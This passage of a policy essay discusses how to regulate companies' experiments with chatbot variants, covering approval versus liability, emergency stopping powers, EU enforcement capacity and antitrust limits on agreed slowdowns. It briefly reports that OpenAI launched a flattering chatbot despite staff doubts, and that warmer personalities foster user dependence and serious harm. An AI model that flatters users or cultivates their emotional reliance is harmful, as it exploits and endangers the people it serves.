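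Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) pay more attention to timing in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In the first phase of their model, a company runs costly experiments on a product of unknown quality. It launches the product if the results are good enough and abandons it if they are bad enough. In the second phase, people keep learning about the product while it is in use, and the company can withdraw it after enough bad news. The company's gains and losses differ from society's, so it may launch too early or withdraw too late.

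They then compare three ways of correcting this. Their main results are that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it, and that liability should give way when the product greatly benefits people other than its maker, because it would discourage something valuable. When those benefits are small, liability is useful for discouraging excessive experiments.

The case for lenient approval rests on learning quickly after a launch. Suppose that a variant has a 70% chance of being good, which is worth 1 point a week, and a 30% chance of being bad, which costs 4 points a week. It would stay in use for 11 weeks, but the company would withdraw a bad one after t weeks:

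expected value = 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 4 × t = 7.7 − 1.2t

Launching is worth 6.5 points if bad news arrives after one week, but does more harm than good if the news takes more than about six and a half weeks. A regulator could therefore be lenient about a coding assistant whose users complain within the hour, but should be stricter about a new personality, whose harms surface more slowly.

The result on liability also suggests that a company's liability for a change should depend on who benefits from it. More return visits to a warmer chatbot mostly benefit the company, so it should pay for the harm they cause. A fix that helps the chatbot recognise users in crisis does a lot of good that the company can't charge for. If courts punished the company for every flaw in such a fix, it might leave the old version running. A company that tested the fix responsibly could therefore reasonably get some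 protection from liability.

### Who can stop a test in time

The company can act fastest. At the risk assumed earlier, a fully launched warmer chatbot causes 1,000 serious cases a week. A company that rolls it back in a day allows about 140 more cases. A regulator that takes 30 days to decide, as Article 60 permits, would allow about 4,300. The Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic will have taken at least five months from the first disclosure to formal proceedings, and a bad variant could cause about 22,000 cases in that time.

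A judge can order a temporary halt within days, but only if someone brings good evidence. The company holds most of that evidence, and people in an A/B test may not know there is anything to complain about.

The company can act fastest, which is a strong argument for leaving the emergency stop with it. But it also has the most to gain from continuing, and OpenAI launched its flattering model despite doubts among its staff. Under the EU code, the company also decides whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office normally gets the company's report by the time the model goes on sale, but its approval isn't required.

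Anthropic wants governments to have more power than this. Its June 2026 proposal, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, so governments couldn't use the power to block a chatbot for making people dependent. Extending the power to such chatbots would be risky, because an official who can block a personality for being harmful might also be tempted to block one for its political views.

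It seems best to divide enforcement between an oversight body and the courts. A regulator, or an outside board like those that monitor drug trials, would watch risky tests under a stopping rule that the company had filed beforehand. If a result crossed the limit and the company didn't stop the test, that body could order it to. Courts would award compensation to victims and could penalise a company that ignored its own rule. The regulator wouldn't have to judge every variant in advance.

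Enforcement still takes people who can read the results. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU is adding 38 staff to its AI Office to monitor companies, with powers to demand documents and interview employees. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. A few dozen officials can't monitor every A/B test in Europe, so the filing requirement would have to cover only the riskiest tests.

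### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies that fear losing users to faster rivals might want to agree on a shared limit, such as two new personalities a month, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to release fewer chatbot variants could meet the same objection, however good the companies' motives.

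Even talking about slowing AI development carries some legal risk. In September 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. That will be hard to prove, since people can publicly express the same opinion without having agreed to anything, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one.

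Altman is right about much of this. A company can slow its own tests without asking anyone. Rivals can usually also publish research, share methods for measuring emotional reliance and help write a technical standard, as long as they don't use the standard to shut out competitors or limit what each of them sells. The antitrust risk rises when they agree on how many variants to release or how long to wait. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

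An exemption could also be abused. Companies allowed to agree to delay new personalities for safety could use the same meetings to agree to delay a feature that would have forced them all to cut prices. Smaller companies, which rely on quick releases to catch up, would suffer most. If regulators set the limit, every company has to follow it and none needs its rivals' consent. Companies could still lobby for a limit that suits them, but they would have to do it where others can object.
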